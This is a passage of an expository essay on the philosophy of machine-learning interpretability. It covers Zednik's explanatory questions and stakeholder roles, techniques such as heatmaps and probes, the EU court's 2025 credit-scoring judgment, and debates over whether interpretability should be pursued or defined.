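Zednik does not expect single weights to answer how-questions, because changing one weight may alter everything or nothing. He would rather look for intermediate categories. For example, the loan system might combine its data in ways that amount to classing people as "persevering" or "foolhardy", and it might class as foolhardy someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme but seems unremarkable to the bank's staff. Nobody had found such categories in a real loan system. Where-questions come up less often, but investigators may have to recover data from a particular chip after a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and people may want to know in which country a company keeps their records.

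### Looking out at the environment

Zednik then matches roles to questions. Operators mostly need to know what the system does, and creators need to know how and where it does it. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects need to know why. These four roles need to look at the world in which the system learned and in which the bank uses it, so the metaphor of a black box is misleading for them, because it suggests looking inside the system. For example, a lawyer who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the system has learned a link between foreign birth and late repayment, and doesn't need to know which units represent that link. If this is right, Lipton's three kinds of transparency are directly useful mainly to engineers.

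Zednik also writes that people's data belong to them, but the structures and processes that handle the data belong to the company. He thinks this is a good reason for European data protection law to let applicants learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system represented those factors or calculated the result. This is an argument about property, and it does not show that an applicant would have no use for the answer to a how-question.

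Zednik also changes Marr's why-question. Marr's answer for a cash register was that addition is a fair way to charge people, which is a point about the machine's purpose. Zednik follows a later reading of Marr, on which the answer is that the machine's function corresponds to a regularity in its surroundings. But a system can track a real regularity that is the wrong one to act on, as the pneumonia models in Lipton's example did when they learned that asthma patients rarely died.

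### Techniques and the questions they answer

Matching roles to questions makes it possible to judge a technique by the questions it answers. Zednik tries this on three techniques that researchers used at the time.

"Heatmap" is another name for a saliency map. Zednik discusses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the network's output and divides responsibility for it among the units of the previous layer, according to their activity and weights. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. A heatmap therefore describes what the system does in finer detail than a list of inputs and outputs. If RISK looks too high, a teller could first check the entries with the largest shares, and might find the mistyped date of birth.

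A heatmap can also answer a why-question if people can recognise what the highlighted region shows. Zednik uses an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds. Zednik is less convincing on handwritten digits, where he takes a heatmap in the shape of a 2 to show that the network answered "2" because the image depicts a 2. The ink already has that shape, so a heatmap that only traced the ink would look just as good.

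How-questions call for other techniques, such as looking for feature detectors. These are units that respond reliably to a feature, respond to it more than other units do, and affect the output. In 2018 Bau and colleagues studied networks that generate realistic pictures of scenes such as churches, and found groups of units connected with trees. When they switched these units off, trees disappeared from the picture, and when they switched them on, trees appeared, while the rest of the picture stayed convincing. They used the same method to remove unwanted blotches. Creators need this kind of knowledge because it lets them change the system. If the units sit in one place on specialised hardware, finding them also answers a where-question.

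Often many units share the work, and there is no detector to find. For such cases Zednik recommends diagnostic classifiers, which Hupkes and colleagues had used in 2018 to study networks that do arithmetic. These networks read an expression such as (5-((2-3)+7)) from left to right, one symbol at a time. A network could use a recursive strategy, which works out each bracket when it closes. Or it could use a cumulative strategy, which keeps a running total and reverses a plus or minus sign whenever the brackets require it. Removing the brackets gives 5 − 2 + 3 − 7, so the two strategies hold different numbers along the way:

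| After reading | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| the last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

After the "3", a network using the recursive strategy should hold −1 and one using the cumulative strategy should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network, called a diagnostic classifier, to read a number from the first network's hidden units after each symbol. These numbers fitted the cumulative strategy better.

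Both strategies end with −1, and they reach the same final value for every other expression of this kind. So someone could know what such a network computes for every possible input and still not know how it computes it. This is better evidence than the loan example that the four questions are distinct.

Zednik saw two weaknesses in diagnostic classifiers. Researchers have to know beforehand which strategies the network might be using, and reading a number from the hidden units does not let anyone change the network's behaviour. Later work has dealt with the second weakness. After finding a number with one of these classifiers, now usually called probes, researchers often alter the activity that carries it and see whether the output changes. This also helps them check whether the network uses the number, since a number can be present in the hidden units without being used. Since 2023, researchers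 have used sparse autoencoders to identify features that many units share. These are extra networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers who study circuits try to find out how such features affect one another. The newer techniques still answer how-questions, so Zednik's way of grading techniques is less dated than his examples.

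### How well roles predict questions

Zednik's matching of roles to questions is less secure than the questions themselves, and he is inconsistent about it. In the body of his paper he says examiners need why-questions answered, but in the conclusion he groups them with creators, who ask how-questions. Either could be right, since a regulator who wants to know whether a model discriminates is asking why, while one who has to check a proposed repair will probably need to know how the model works.

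The paper by Tomsett and colleagues from which Zednik took the roles also contains counterexamples. They write that a loan applicant may want to know how to change her behaviour to get a lower risk score. The bank has to tell her what RISK would be for a different input. That is part of $f$, so by Zednik's definition she is asking a what-question. Data-subjects may want to know what will happen if the bank deletes their records, and answering them requires some knowledge of how the model works. A neural network stays the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model changes at once, because it compares each new case with the stored records.

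*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues more generally that schemes based on roles are too coarse, treat roles as more static than they are, and mix up what people need with how much they know. For example, an auditor who knows much less about machine learning than a developer might still want tools that examine single cases in the same detail.

Zednik hedges his matching of people to questions with words like "most likely", and it seems defensible as a rough tendency, though it doesn't show that "opaque" has several senses. Humphreys gave the word one definition with a blank for the person, much as "affordable" leaves a blank for the buyer. But a house's price is the same kind of fact for every buyer, while changing the person in Humphreys's definition can change the kind of fact that is missing, from a date format to a statistical pattern to a sequence of internal states. No single measure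 of how much somebody knows about a model would capture that difference.

### Who uses explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used or studied explanations. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were not a random sample.

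Engineers were by far the most common users of explanations. The researchers list eight examples of explanations in use, five for machine learning engineers and three for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None was for the people affected by the decisions. Organisations kept explanations internal because they often conflicted with the judgement of experts, some took too long to compute, and some might have revealed private data.

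The most common technique was to score the importance of each feature for a single prediction, usually with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The time needed to compute exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so companies use approximations. One firm that worked with banks could report, for example, that a customer's age accounted for 55% of a decision. It showed these results to the banks' decision-makers and hoped to show them to customers eventually.

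These findings do not fit Zednik's matching well. In his scheme, engineers are creators, who should mainly ask how-questions. But most of them used feature importance, which answers what- and why-questions, and nobody Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using in practice a technique that explains a whole model. One company analysed videos of drivers' faces and found that its detector of raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Its engineers needed to know this fact about a regularity in the world. However, Zednik does say that creators can use heatmaps to decide what to change. Engineers in 2019 may also have lacked the tools they needed and used what was available.

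Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied practitioners in industry and divided the people involved into model builders, model breakers and model consumers. What counted as interpretable depended on the stage of the project as well as a person's role, and the people involved negotiated it among themselves.

### Values and aims

Some critics think that a scheme of roles and questions leaves out why people want explanations. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik's framework covers only what people need to know and omits social and moral values. The framework also leaves out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who assess explanations without having any of the six roles. One could perhaps stretch the examiner role to include them, so the omission of values is the more serious objection.

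Kasirzadeh's main example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the algorithm rejected her because she is a woman, and somebody tells her so. The explanation is true and she understands it, but Kasirzadeh denies that it is a good one, because the algorithm should never have used her gender. Kasirzadeh seems to confuse explaining a decision with justifying it. "Because you are a woman" is an excellent explanation of the rejection even though it is a terrible justification for it, and Nora would need that explanation to take the employer to court.

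Another part of the objection is harder to answer. Kasirzadeh divides an algorithmic decision into five stages and observes that most techniques address only two of them, the system's way of reasoning and the features on which a result depends. Nora can't learn from these techniques why the developers chose those training data, or why they described people by those features. One real system for allocating extra health care used the predicted cost of patients' care to measure how much they would benefit, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Heatmaps of such a system could be flawless, and Zednik's why-question would have an answer, because the system tracked costs, which are a real pattern in the world. Asking Marr's original question, why this is the right thing to compute, would have exposed the mistake of using cost to measure benefit, so the gap seems to come from Zednik's narrower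 version of the question.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, begin with people's aims. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties, deployers (such as a hospital manager who decides to introduce a system) and regulators. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), which relates explanation methods to European law, still uses these five classes. From more than 100 publications, Langer and colleagues collected 29 aims that explanations are supposed to serve, including safety, privacy and scientific insight. In their model, a technique provides information, the information improves somebody's understanding, and that understanding helps achieve the aim.

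They add a distinction that helps with Nora's case. People want a system to be fair, and they also want to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can always help them tell. It cannot make an unfair system fair, though it may show somebody what to repair. Langer and colleagues also say that not every aim deserves to be met. A candidate with a low score on a hiring test may want to know the reason, but an explanation could help people cheat on the test and so make it useless.

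There was little evidence that explanations serve these aims. Of the publications that connected explanations with trust, the most popular aim, 67 did not test the connection. Of the eleven that did, two found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Langer and colleagues also admit that they often had to use common sense to decide which people had which aims. Zednik did much the same, since he did not ask any tellers or applicants what they wanted to know.

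### What a refused customer must be told

Courts have to decide what a person affected by an automated decision is entitled to know. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Zednik left that dispute to them, but suggested reading "the logic involved" as the regularities that the system has learned, such as a link between low income and unpaid loans, because applicants need why-questions answered.

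*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment of 27 February 2025, describes a case that closely resembles the loan example. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, the customer's credit score was good, which must have made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this decision asked the EU court what Dun & Bradstreet should do in practice.

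The EU court answered that Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because it would not be concise and intelligible. If Dun & Bradstreet reported a different result to the customer from the one it used, it must explain the difference.

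The judgment supports Zednik's basic idea. An algorithm and a list of its steps are about as complete an answer to a how-question as anyone could give, and the court found them inadequate because this person could not use them to understand and challenge the decision. (The court also wants the explanation to be both concise and true to the actual procedure, and these can conflict, as Watson and Floridi argued in general terms in 2020.)

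It fits his claim about why-questions less well. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that people who often move house tend to miss payments. Even if this were true and the system had learned it, it would not tell her whether her own moves had counted against her, or how heavily. The court requires the firm to tell her how it used her data.

The court's suggestion about different data also goes beyond Zednik's reading. It resembles what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that she would have received the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. If $x$ is her record and $d$ measures the distance between two records, the method looks for the nearest record $c$ with a different outcome:

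$$\min_{c}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

Such an explanation describes a small part of $f$, so it answers a what-question, and Zednik held that the GDPR did not cover what-questions. He could reply that the customer cares about her income and not about a variable called INCOME, so she is still asking about the world. That would reconcile his claim with the judgment, but most what-questions would then count as why-questions. Kasirzadeh warns that companies could use such comparisons to hide the factors that mattered. The requirement to describe the principles actually applied looks like a good safeguard against this.

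The judgment also weakens his argument from property, because the firm's ownership of its methods is relevant to what the customer may learn about them but does not settle it. If a firm thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law must not automatically deny access whenever there is a trade secret.

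Another gap in the scheme is that its roles identify who needs an explanation but not who has to give it. The phone company was the executor here, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* traces this to a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the same court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which treats techniques as means to particular people's ends, mentions a proposal to consider the relation between the person or organization giving an explanation and the one receiving it.

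When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives the people affected a right to ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it should matter most when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not apply. None of Zednik's four questions covers the system's role in a human decision. An applicant might want to know whether the back-office employee simply followed the 0.794 or weighed it against a letter from her employer, and nobody could find that out by studying the model.

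It is uncertain when people will be able to use this right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, reports that the EU adopted a revision of the Act in June 2026 that moves the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 is not in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it may not share the new date, but it could be hard to enforce before the rules that define those systems apply. Before the revision, Soares warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) that a delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the Act's oversight, because the Act is not retroactive.

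## Proposals since 2019 to drop the term or give it one definition

Lipton and Zednik both thought a request for an interpretable model is incomplete, and wanted people to complete it. Krishnan would rather people ask for what they ultimately want, such as a fair model, without mentioning interpretability. Other writers keep the word and try to give it a single definition.

### Krishnan's case for pursuing the goals directly

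Krishnan complains that nobody has said clearly what "interpretable" means when applied to an algorithm. Defining it as "understandable" helps little, because this doesn't settle what people are supposed to understand. Pedeferri's summary *Against Interpretability* (2021), which has the same title as Krishnan's paper, lists some candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Without an account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a formal definition is good either. For example, an engineer might propose to call a model interpretable if most of its weights are zero.

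People who ask why a model refused someone a loan often want to know whether the refusal was justified. Tracing signals through a network does not tell them. Krishnan compares such tracing to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons fired.

Krishnan's main argument is that interpretability is usually a means to some further end. Talk of a "black box problem" treats one possible solution as the problem, so people overlook other solutions. A bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its model wrongly refuses men and women, or change the gender in a thousand records and count how many decisions change. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model deserves its doctors' trust can run a trial. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes philosophers called reliabilists who take this view of medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs that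 work for reasons nobody fully understands, so reliabilists would accept an opaque model on the same sort of evidence.

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) mentions a case that supports Krishnan's argument. Facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with dark skin. Researchers traced this to training data that consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced the gap. They did not need to know what any unit in the network was doing to diagnose or remedy the problem.

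Krishnan's conclusion is milder than the paper's title suggests. In a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan says it "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Grote applies Krishnan's approach to medicine and still favours interpretability. He starts from two purposes, that a model should work on new patients and that it should help doctors make good decisions. He grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first, since a model trained on enough varied data might work anywhere. But privacy rules keep medical data sets small, and the data contain too many misleading features to remove them all. A 2021 study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote also argues that a model's measured accuracy carries over to new settings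 less reliably than a drug's effect in a randomised trial. He therefore prefers models designed to be at least partly interpretable. His argument doesn't refute Krishnan, because he has a definite purpose in mind, but it suggests that much of the work on interpretability would continue under another name.

### Is interpretability like money?

Beisbart and Räz replied to Krishnan in 2022 that interpretability may have value in itself. Astronomers want to understand distant stars even if nobody will ever use the knowledge, and people may likewise want to understand a powerful model. This argument is hard to refute, but it probably wouldn't persuade a hospital to pay for a more interpretable model.

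They also replied that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. People want money for what it buys, yet it would be odd to advise them to ignore money and pursue food, housing and holidays directly.

The problem with this reply is that money serves so many purposes because it is interchangeable. The same ten euros can buy lunch or go towards the rent. If interpretability is several properties, they are not interchangeable. A heatmap that helps a bank teller find a mistyped date will not tell an engineer which intermediate steps to change, and nobody can convert it into something that will. On a pluralist view, interpretability is more like a set of vouchers, each valid in a single shop. It therefore makes sense to ask people who want interpretability what they want it for, which is more or less what Krishnan asks.

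The reply works better for one kind of interpretability at a time. Reading the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, revealed problems that nobody had been looking for, whereas an audit for discrimination finds only the faults that someone thought to test for. A property that helps people notice unexpected faults is, like money, worth having before they know exactly what they will use it for. Beisbart and Räz could therefore use the reply to defend decomposability, but not interpretability in general if they also hold that interpretability is several things.

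### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Sullivan (2022) gives Krishnan some support from the philosophy of science. Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's complexity or opacity. More and more scientists use opaque models, and on this view they don't have to give up understanding to do so, even though simple models seem to provide more of it.

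Sullivan's example is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so they can learn something from the network even if nobody can follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that was supposed to tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It was just as opaque, but scientists could learn much less from it because there was little independent evidence that facial appearance is related to sexual orientation.

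If Sullivan is right, scientists who want to learn about the world should often spend their time gathering evidence rather than examining how the model works. This supports Krishnan's position for one of the aims on Lipton's list, but not for the others. *ML interpretability* (Räz 2024) distinguishes understanding something *with* a model from understanding the model itself, and a refused loan applicant wants to understand the model or its decision.

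The melanoma example also assumes that the network bases its answers on the moles, since evidence about moles is relevant only if it does. Doctors had good reason to think that X-rays show signs of lung disease, but many of the Covid-19 models were using text markers instead. To discover this, researchers had to find out what the models relied on, which is a modest kind of interpretability. Räz and Beisbart have also disputed Sullivan's claim, as Räz notes. Sullivan gives good reason to doubt that scientists need to know everything about how a model works, but no good reason to think they can do without knowing anything about it.

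### Explaining first and interpreting afterwards

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that there may be other ways to achieve Krishnan's goals but see no reason to stop defining the term. Their definition starts from the claim that neural networks are already explainable.

Their example is a network with 18 layers that classifies mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. They apply four standard accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science:

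- On the *deductive-nomological* account, one explains something by deducing it from a law and some particular facts. If someone lists all the weights, the values of the pixels and the rule that the most probable class wins, the classification follows.
- On the *inductive-statistical* account, an explanation makes the thing to be explained probable. The training procedure and the training data make it probable that the network's answers are accurate.
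- On the *causal-mechanical* account, one traces causal processes and the points at which they interact, such as the signals that pass between units.
- On the *new mechanist* account, one describes the parts and activities that regularly produce the result, here the units and layers and what they do.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. A valid deduction is still valid with a million extra premises. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes a network less explainable, but does make the explanation harder to understand, to a degree that depends on the person. On this view, people who describe a trade-off between accuracy and explainability should call it a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

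Erasmus and colleagues treat interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get another that is easier to understand. They draw three distinctions between ways of doing this.

An interpretation is *total* if it changes every part of the explanation: what it explains, what does the explaining, and the reasoning that connects them. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable $v$ throughout, and $v$ stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray. Replacing $v$ with those words everywhere is a total interpretation. A *partial* interpretation leaves at least one part unchanged. For example, a shorter proof from the same premises to the same conclusion changes only the reasoning.

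An explanation is *local* relative to a more *global* one if it covers only some of the cases the global one covers. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to compute the absolute value, $|x|$. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler explanation that the output equals the input.

An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network's function $f$ with a simpler function $g$ that gives similar outputs, so that a quantity such as

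$$\int (f(x) - g(x))^2 \, dx$$

is small. Training a decision tree to imitate a network is an example. An *isomorphic* interpretation puts the same content in a more familiar form, like a translation into a language one can read.

The absolute-value network makes it easy to see how the last two distinctions combine. A network with two hidden units can compute the function as

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

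Rewriting $f$ as $|x|$ loses nothing, so it is an isomorphic interpretation. The best straight-line approximation of $f$ between −1 and 1 is $g(x) = 1/2$, which is off by as much as 1/2 and wrongly implies that the input makes no difference. For positive inputs alone, the line $g(x) = x$ is exact. LIME relies on the same idea, and is both local and approximative. Approximating a whole network is harder. Erasmus and colleagues observe that trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, so the gain in understanding shrinks as the imitation improves.

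One objection is that this definition is a stipulation that departs from ordinary usage, since people usually call models interpretable, not explanations. Erasmus and colleagues answer that such uses are "derivative" of theirs. But a small decision tree is a standard example of an interpretable model because it hardly needs interpreting. By their definition it qualifies only trivially, since its explanation is already easy to understand. An enormous network also qualifies if someone can make its explanation slightly easier to understand. This seems to miss what people mean when they say the tree is more interpretable than the network.

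Erasmus and colleagues can fairly reply that the word has no settled usage, so anyone defining it has to choose among uses. A stipulated definition can be useful, and theirs describes a lot of what researchers do, but it can't show that researchers who used the word differently were all talking about the same thing.

The single definition also leaves open what makes an explanation understandable. Erasmus and colleagues admit that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding this. A person might prefer one explanation because it is short and another because its terms are familiar, and these are roughly the differences between Lipton's kinds of transparency. The definition therefore still contains this variety, within the word "understandable".

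Erasmus and colleagues' claim that networks are already explainable is also weaker than it sounds. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that some bad explanations fit the deductive account, so fitting it does little to show that an explanation is good. Erasmus and colleagues themselves discuss an example in which someone explains why some salt dissolved by citing the law that salt dissolves in water, and adds that a witch had put a spell on this salt. The deduction is still valid, and Erasmus and colleagues would count it as an explanation, though a poor one.

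### Understanding as the common aim

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) says that an explanation in the traditional sense has to be true and has to reveal the causes or laws behind a decision. He says nobody can achieve this for an opaque network, partly because training involves randomness. He would instead define the field's aim as understanding, which allows some falsehood, much as a subway map is useful although it distorts distances.

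This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both sides think the difficulty lies in understanding. Randomness in training does not prevent anyone from calculating what the finished network will do with a given input, so the deduction that Erasmus and colleagues describe exists. But Páez is right that people would understand little more after reading it, and Erasmus and colleagues agree.

Páez then asks whether understanding a decision differs from understanding a model. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from *objectual* understanding, which is understanding a whole subject or system. Páez gives the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer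 such questions, he would need to know something about the atmosphere as a whole. Páez infers that understanding why something happened is a local form of objectual understanding. Likewise, people can't understand a model's decision without some understanding of the model. If so, Lipton's transparency and post-hoc explanation are meant to provide more and less extensive forms of the same understanding.

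Páez contrasts mechanistic understanding with functional understanding. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner wanted to wake up at seven. Someone who knows only the owner's reason has a functional understanding of the beep, while a mechanistic understanding requires knowing about the circuit. According to Páez, LIME and saliency maps give people only functional understanding of a model, since they show which inputs go with which outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. He thinks settling for functional understanding amounts to trusting an oracle. Users could not tell whether the patterns would hold in new conditions, and nobody could work out who was to blame for a harmful decision. He recommends proxy models, such as decision trees that approximate the network. A proxy should match the network closely, come with clear information about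 its limits and suit its users.

Proxies may not avoid the problem. Developers can train a proxy tree on only the network's inputs and outputs, and its branches then need not correspond to anything inside the network. If LIME gives only functional understanding, such a tree seems to do the same over a wider range of inputs. And if functional understanding is a different kind, Páez has found at least two kinds of understanding that people might want. He ranks one above the other, but a loan applicant who wants a lower risk score might reasonably disagree with his ranking.

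### Four simple models

Räz starts with models that most researchers already consider interpretable. He asks only how well people can grasp the function that a trained model computes, and sets aside its inner workings and its accuracy about the world. If interpretability is a single property, it should be easy to find in this narrow case.

A linear model computes

$$f(x) = \beta + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

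Raising $x_1$ by one unit always changes the output by $w_1$, whatever the other inputs are. Someone who knows how the model behaves around one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. A decision tree computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \, I(x \in R_i)$$

where the $R_i$ are the regions into which the tree's questions divide the inputs, $c_i$ is the prediction for region $R_i$, and $I$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The prediction in one region reveals nothing about the prediction in the next, so a reader has to start with the whole tree and work down. The only functions that both kinds of model can represent exactly are constants, which give everyone the same prediction. Räz concludes that people grasp the two kinds of model in different ways, and that no mathematical property such as smoothness explains why both are easy.

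He then looks at two more flexible models. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, like the pneumonia model without its terms for pairs of inputs. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) add up products of bent lines such as $\max(0, x_1 - 3)$, so inputs can interact but each piece stays simple. MARS combines features of linear models and trees, but it does not unite their two kinds of interpretability. Its measure of complexity adds a penalty associated with linear models to one associated with trees, and there is no theory for how to weight them.

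From these cases, Räz identifies four things that tend to make a model less interpretable: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. There is no fixed way to weigh these against each other. Additive models allow complicated curves but no interactions, whereas MARS allows interactions but keeps the pieces simple. A small tree can be easy to read even if it contains interactions among many inputs, because those interactions consist of yes-or-no questions.

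Räz thinks one can say quite clearly, for each kind of model, what people grasp and how they do it. With an additive model, for example, they see from the formula that the inputs contribute separately, then look at the graph of each contribution. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. He concludes, against Krishnan, that the variety is no reason to stop pursuing interpretability as a goal in itself.

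This answers Krishnan's charge of vagueness, at least for the narrow kind of interpretability that Räz studies, but it does not explain why anyone should want that kind. The comparison with proofs also suits a weaker view than his own, that interpretability is one thing people can achieve in several ways. Proofs that use different methods all have to meet the same standard, that each step follows from what came before. But two models can rank in opposite orders on different dimensions of Räz's four, so the dimensions are more like separate properties, such as strength and stamina, than different ways to achieve one thing.

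### Sorting explanations by what explains what

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz proposes classifying kinds of interpretability by which part of supervised learning someone wants explained and which parts are used to explain it. He distinguishes five parts: the system in the world, the data drawn from it, the function that the model computes, the model itself and the training procedure.

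| What someone wants explained | What does the explaining | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One output of the function | The model | A saliency map |
| The function | The model and the training procedure | A theory of why trained networks do well on new data |
| The function | The function and some new data | Testing a sealed model on unfamiliar cases |
| The system in the world | The function or the model | Learning about a disease from a model of patients |

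Zednik and others have claimed that people affected by decisions don't need to know about a model's inner workings. Räz replies that these people may not want the inner workings explained, but may still want an explanation of the decision that draws on them. An applicant with no interest in neural networks could still get a better explanation of why she was refused from someone who could look inside the model.

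The classification also shows how much Krishnan's argument depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the facial recognition case, researchers explained the function's errors by the data. Räz's scheme seems to count this as a kind of interpretability, which would mean that the researchers did rely on it. Krishnan could answer that a word that covers every explanation of any part of machine learning is hardly worth keeping. Even if each explanation is about only one of the five parts, the scheme has 155 types, because there are 31 ways to choose one or more parts to do the explaining. Räz hopes that only a limited number of reasonable questions and acceptable answers will remain, but he says that nobody has identified them yet.

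### Explanations without causes

Räz's scheme specifies which parts an explanation connects, but not the kind of connection. Buijsman argues that for machine learning models this connection is usually not causal. A model is a mathematical function and, like other software, an abstract specification that many machines can carry out. Strictly speaking, the causes and effects are in the chip that runs the model, not in the model. The causal-mechanical explanation that Erasmus and colleagues give would therefore describe the computer, not the network.

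Buijsman thinks that explanations can show how one thing depends on another without citing causes: if the input had been $x'$ rather than $x$, the output would have been $y'$ rather than $y$. But this dependence seems to go both ways, while the input explains the output and not the other way round. Counterfactual methods even calculate which input would produce a desired output. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model has to process the input before it reaches the output, and this order gives the explanation its direction.

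Some explanations have nothing to do with the order of steps. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose a test for a disease should meet three conditions for men and women alike: it flags the same share of each group, it detects the same share of carriers and it clears the same share of non-carriers. Let $p$ be the share of a group who carry the disease, $t$ the share of carriers the test flags, and $n$ the share of non-carriers it clears. The share of the group that the test flags is

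$$pt + (1-p)(1-n)$$

If $t$ and $n$ are the same for both groups, the difference between the shares flagged is $(p_1 - p_2)(t + n - 1)$. This is zero only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the test flags carriers and non-carriers equally often. For instance, if $t = n = 0.9$ and 20% of women but 10% of men are carriers, the test flags 26% of women and 18% of men. The algebra explains why no useful test with the same $t$ and $n$ for both groups could flag equal shares of these women and men, however it worked. Since there are no steps to put in order, Buijsman concludes that the direction of this explanation must come from somewhere else, and accepts that it has different sources in different cases.

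*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* instead recommends that researchers use strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a network is organised. The two views are partly compatible in practice. Researchers can switch off a unit in a running copy of the network to learn what it does, and Buijsman accepts that such experiments show how the model's output depends on its parts, provided the code and hardware are working properly. But showing that the fairness problem affects every possible classifier requires mathematics, because no study of a particular network's parts could establish this.

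### Which pluralist claims these authors would accept

A pluralist might claim that "interpretable" has several senses, that interpretability has several aspects, or only that several methods can achieve it. Most of these authors do not make these distinctions, so one has to infer which claims they would accept.

They could probably all accept that there are several methods. Krishnan would add that some of the best ways to reach the goals do not involve interpretability.

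They disagree more about whether the word has several senses. Erasmus and colleagues accept that researchers use it in several senses, but want them to stop. Räz writes of different notions of interpretability and counts Krishnan as a pluralist alongside Lipton. That seems too broad a use of "pluralist", because a word can lack a clear meaning without having several clear ones. Páez would presumably deny that there are several senses, since he wants a single account of understanding to replace the competing definitions. Sullivan's claim about evidence and Buijsman's claim about causes are compatible with either answer.

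Räz most clearly supports the claim that interpretability has several aspects, because of his four dimensions. Páez would accept that people can understand more or less of a model, but functional understanding doesn't fit neatly on that scale. Erasmus and colleagues could accept several aspects of understandability, which they leave for others to define. Buijsman's different kinds of explanation could be aspects too, though he doesn't say so. Krishnan would probably reject the claim and argue that people should say what interpretability is before they list its aspects.

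## Watson and Floridi's argument of 2020 that explanatory virtues trade off

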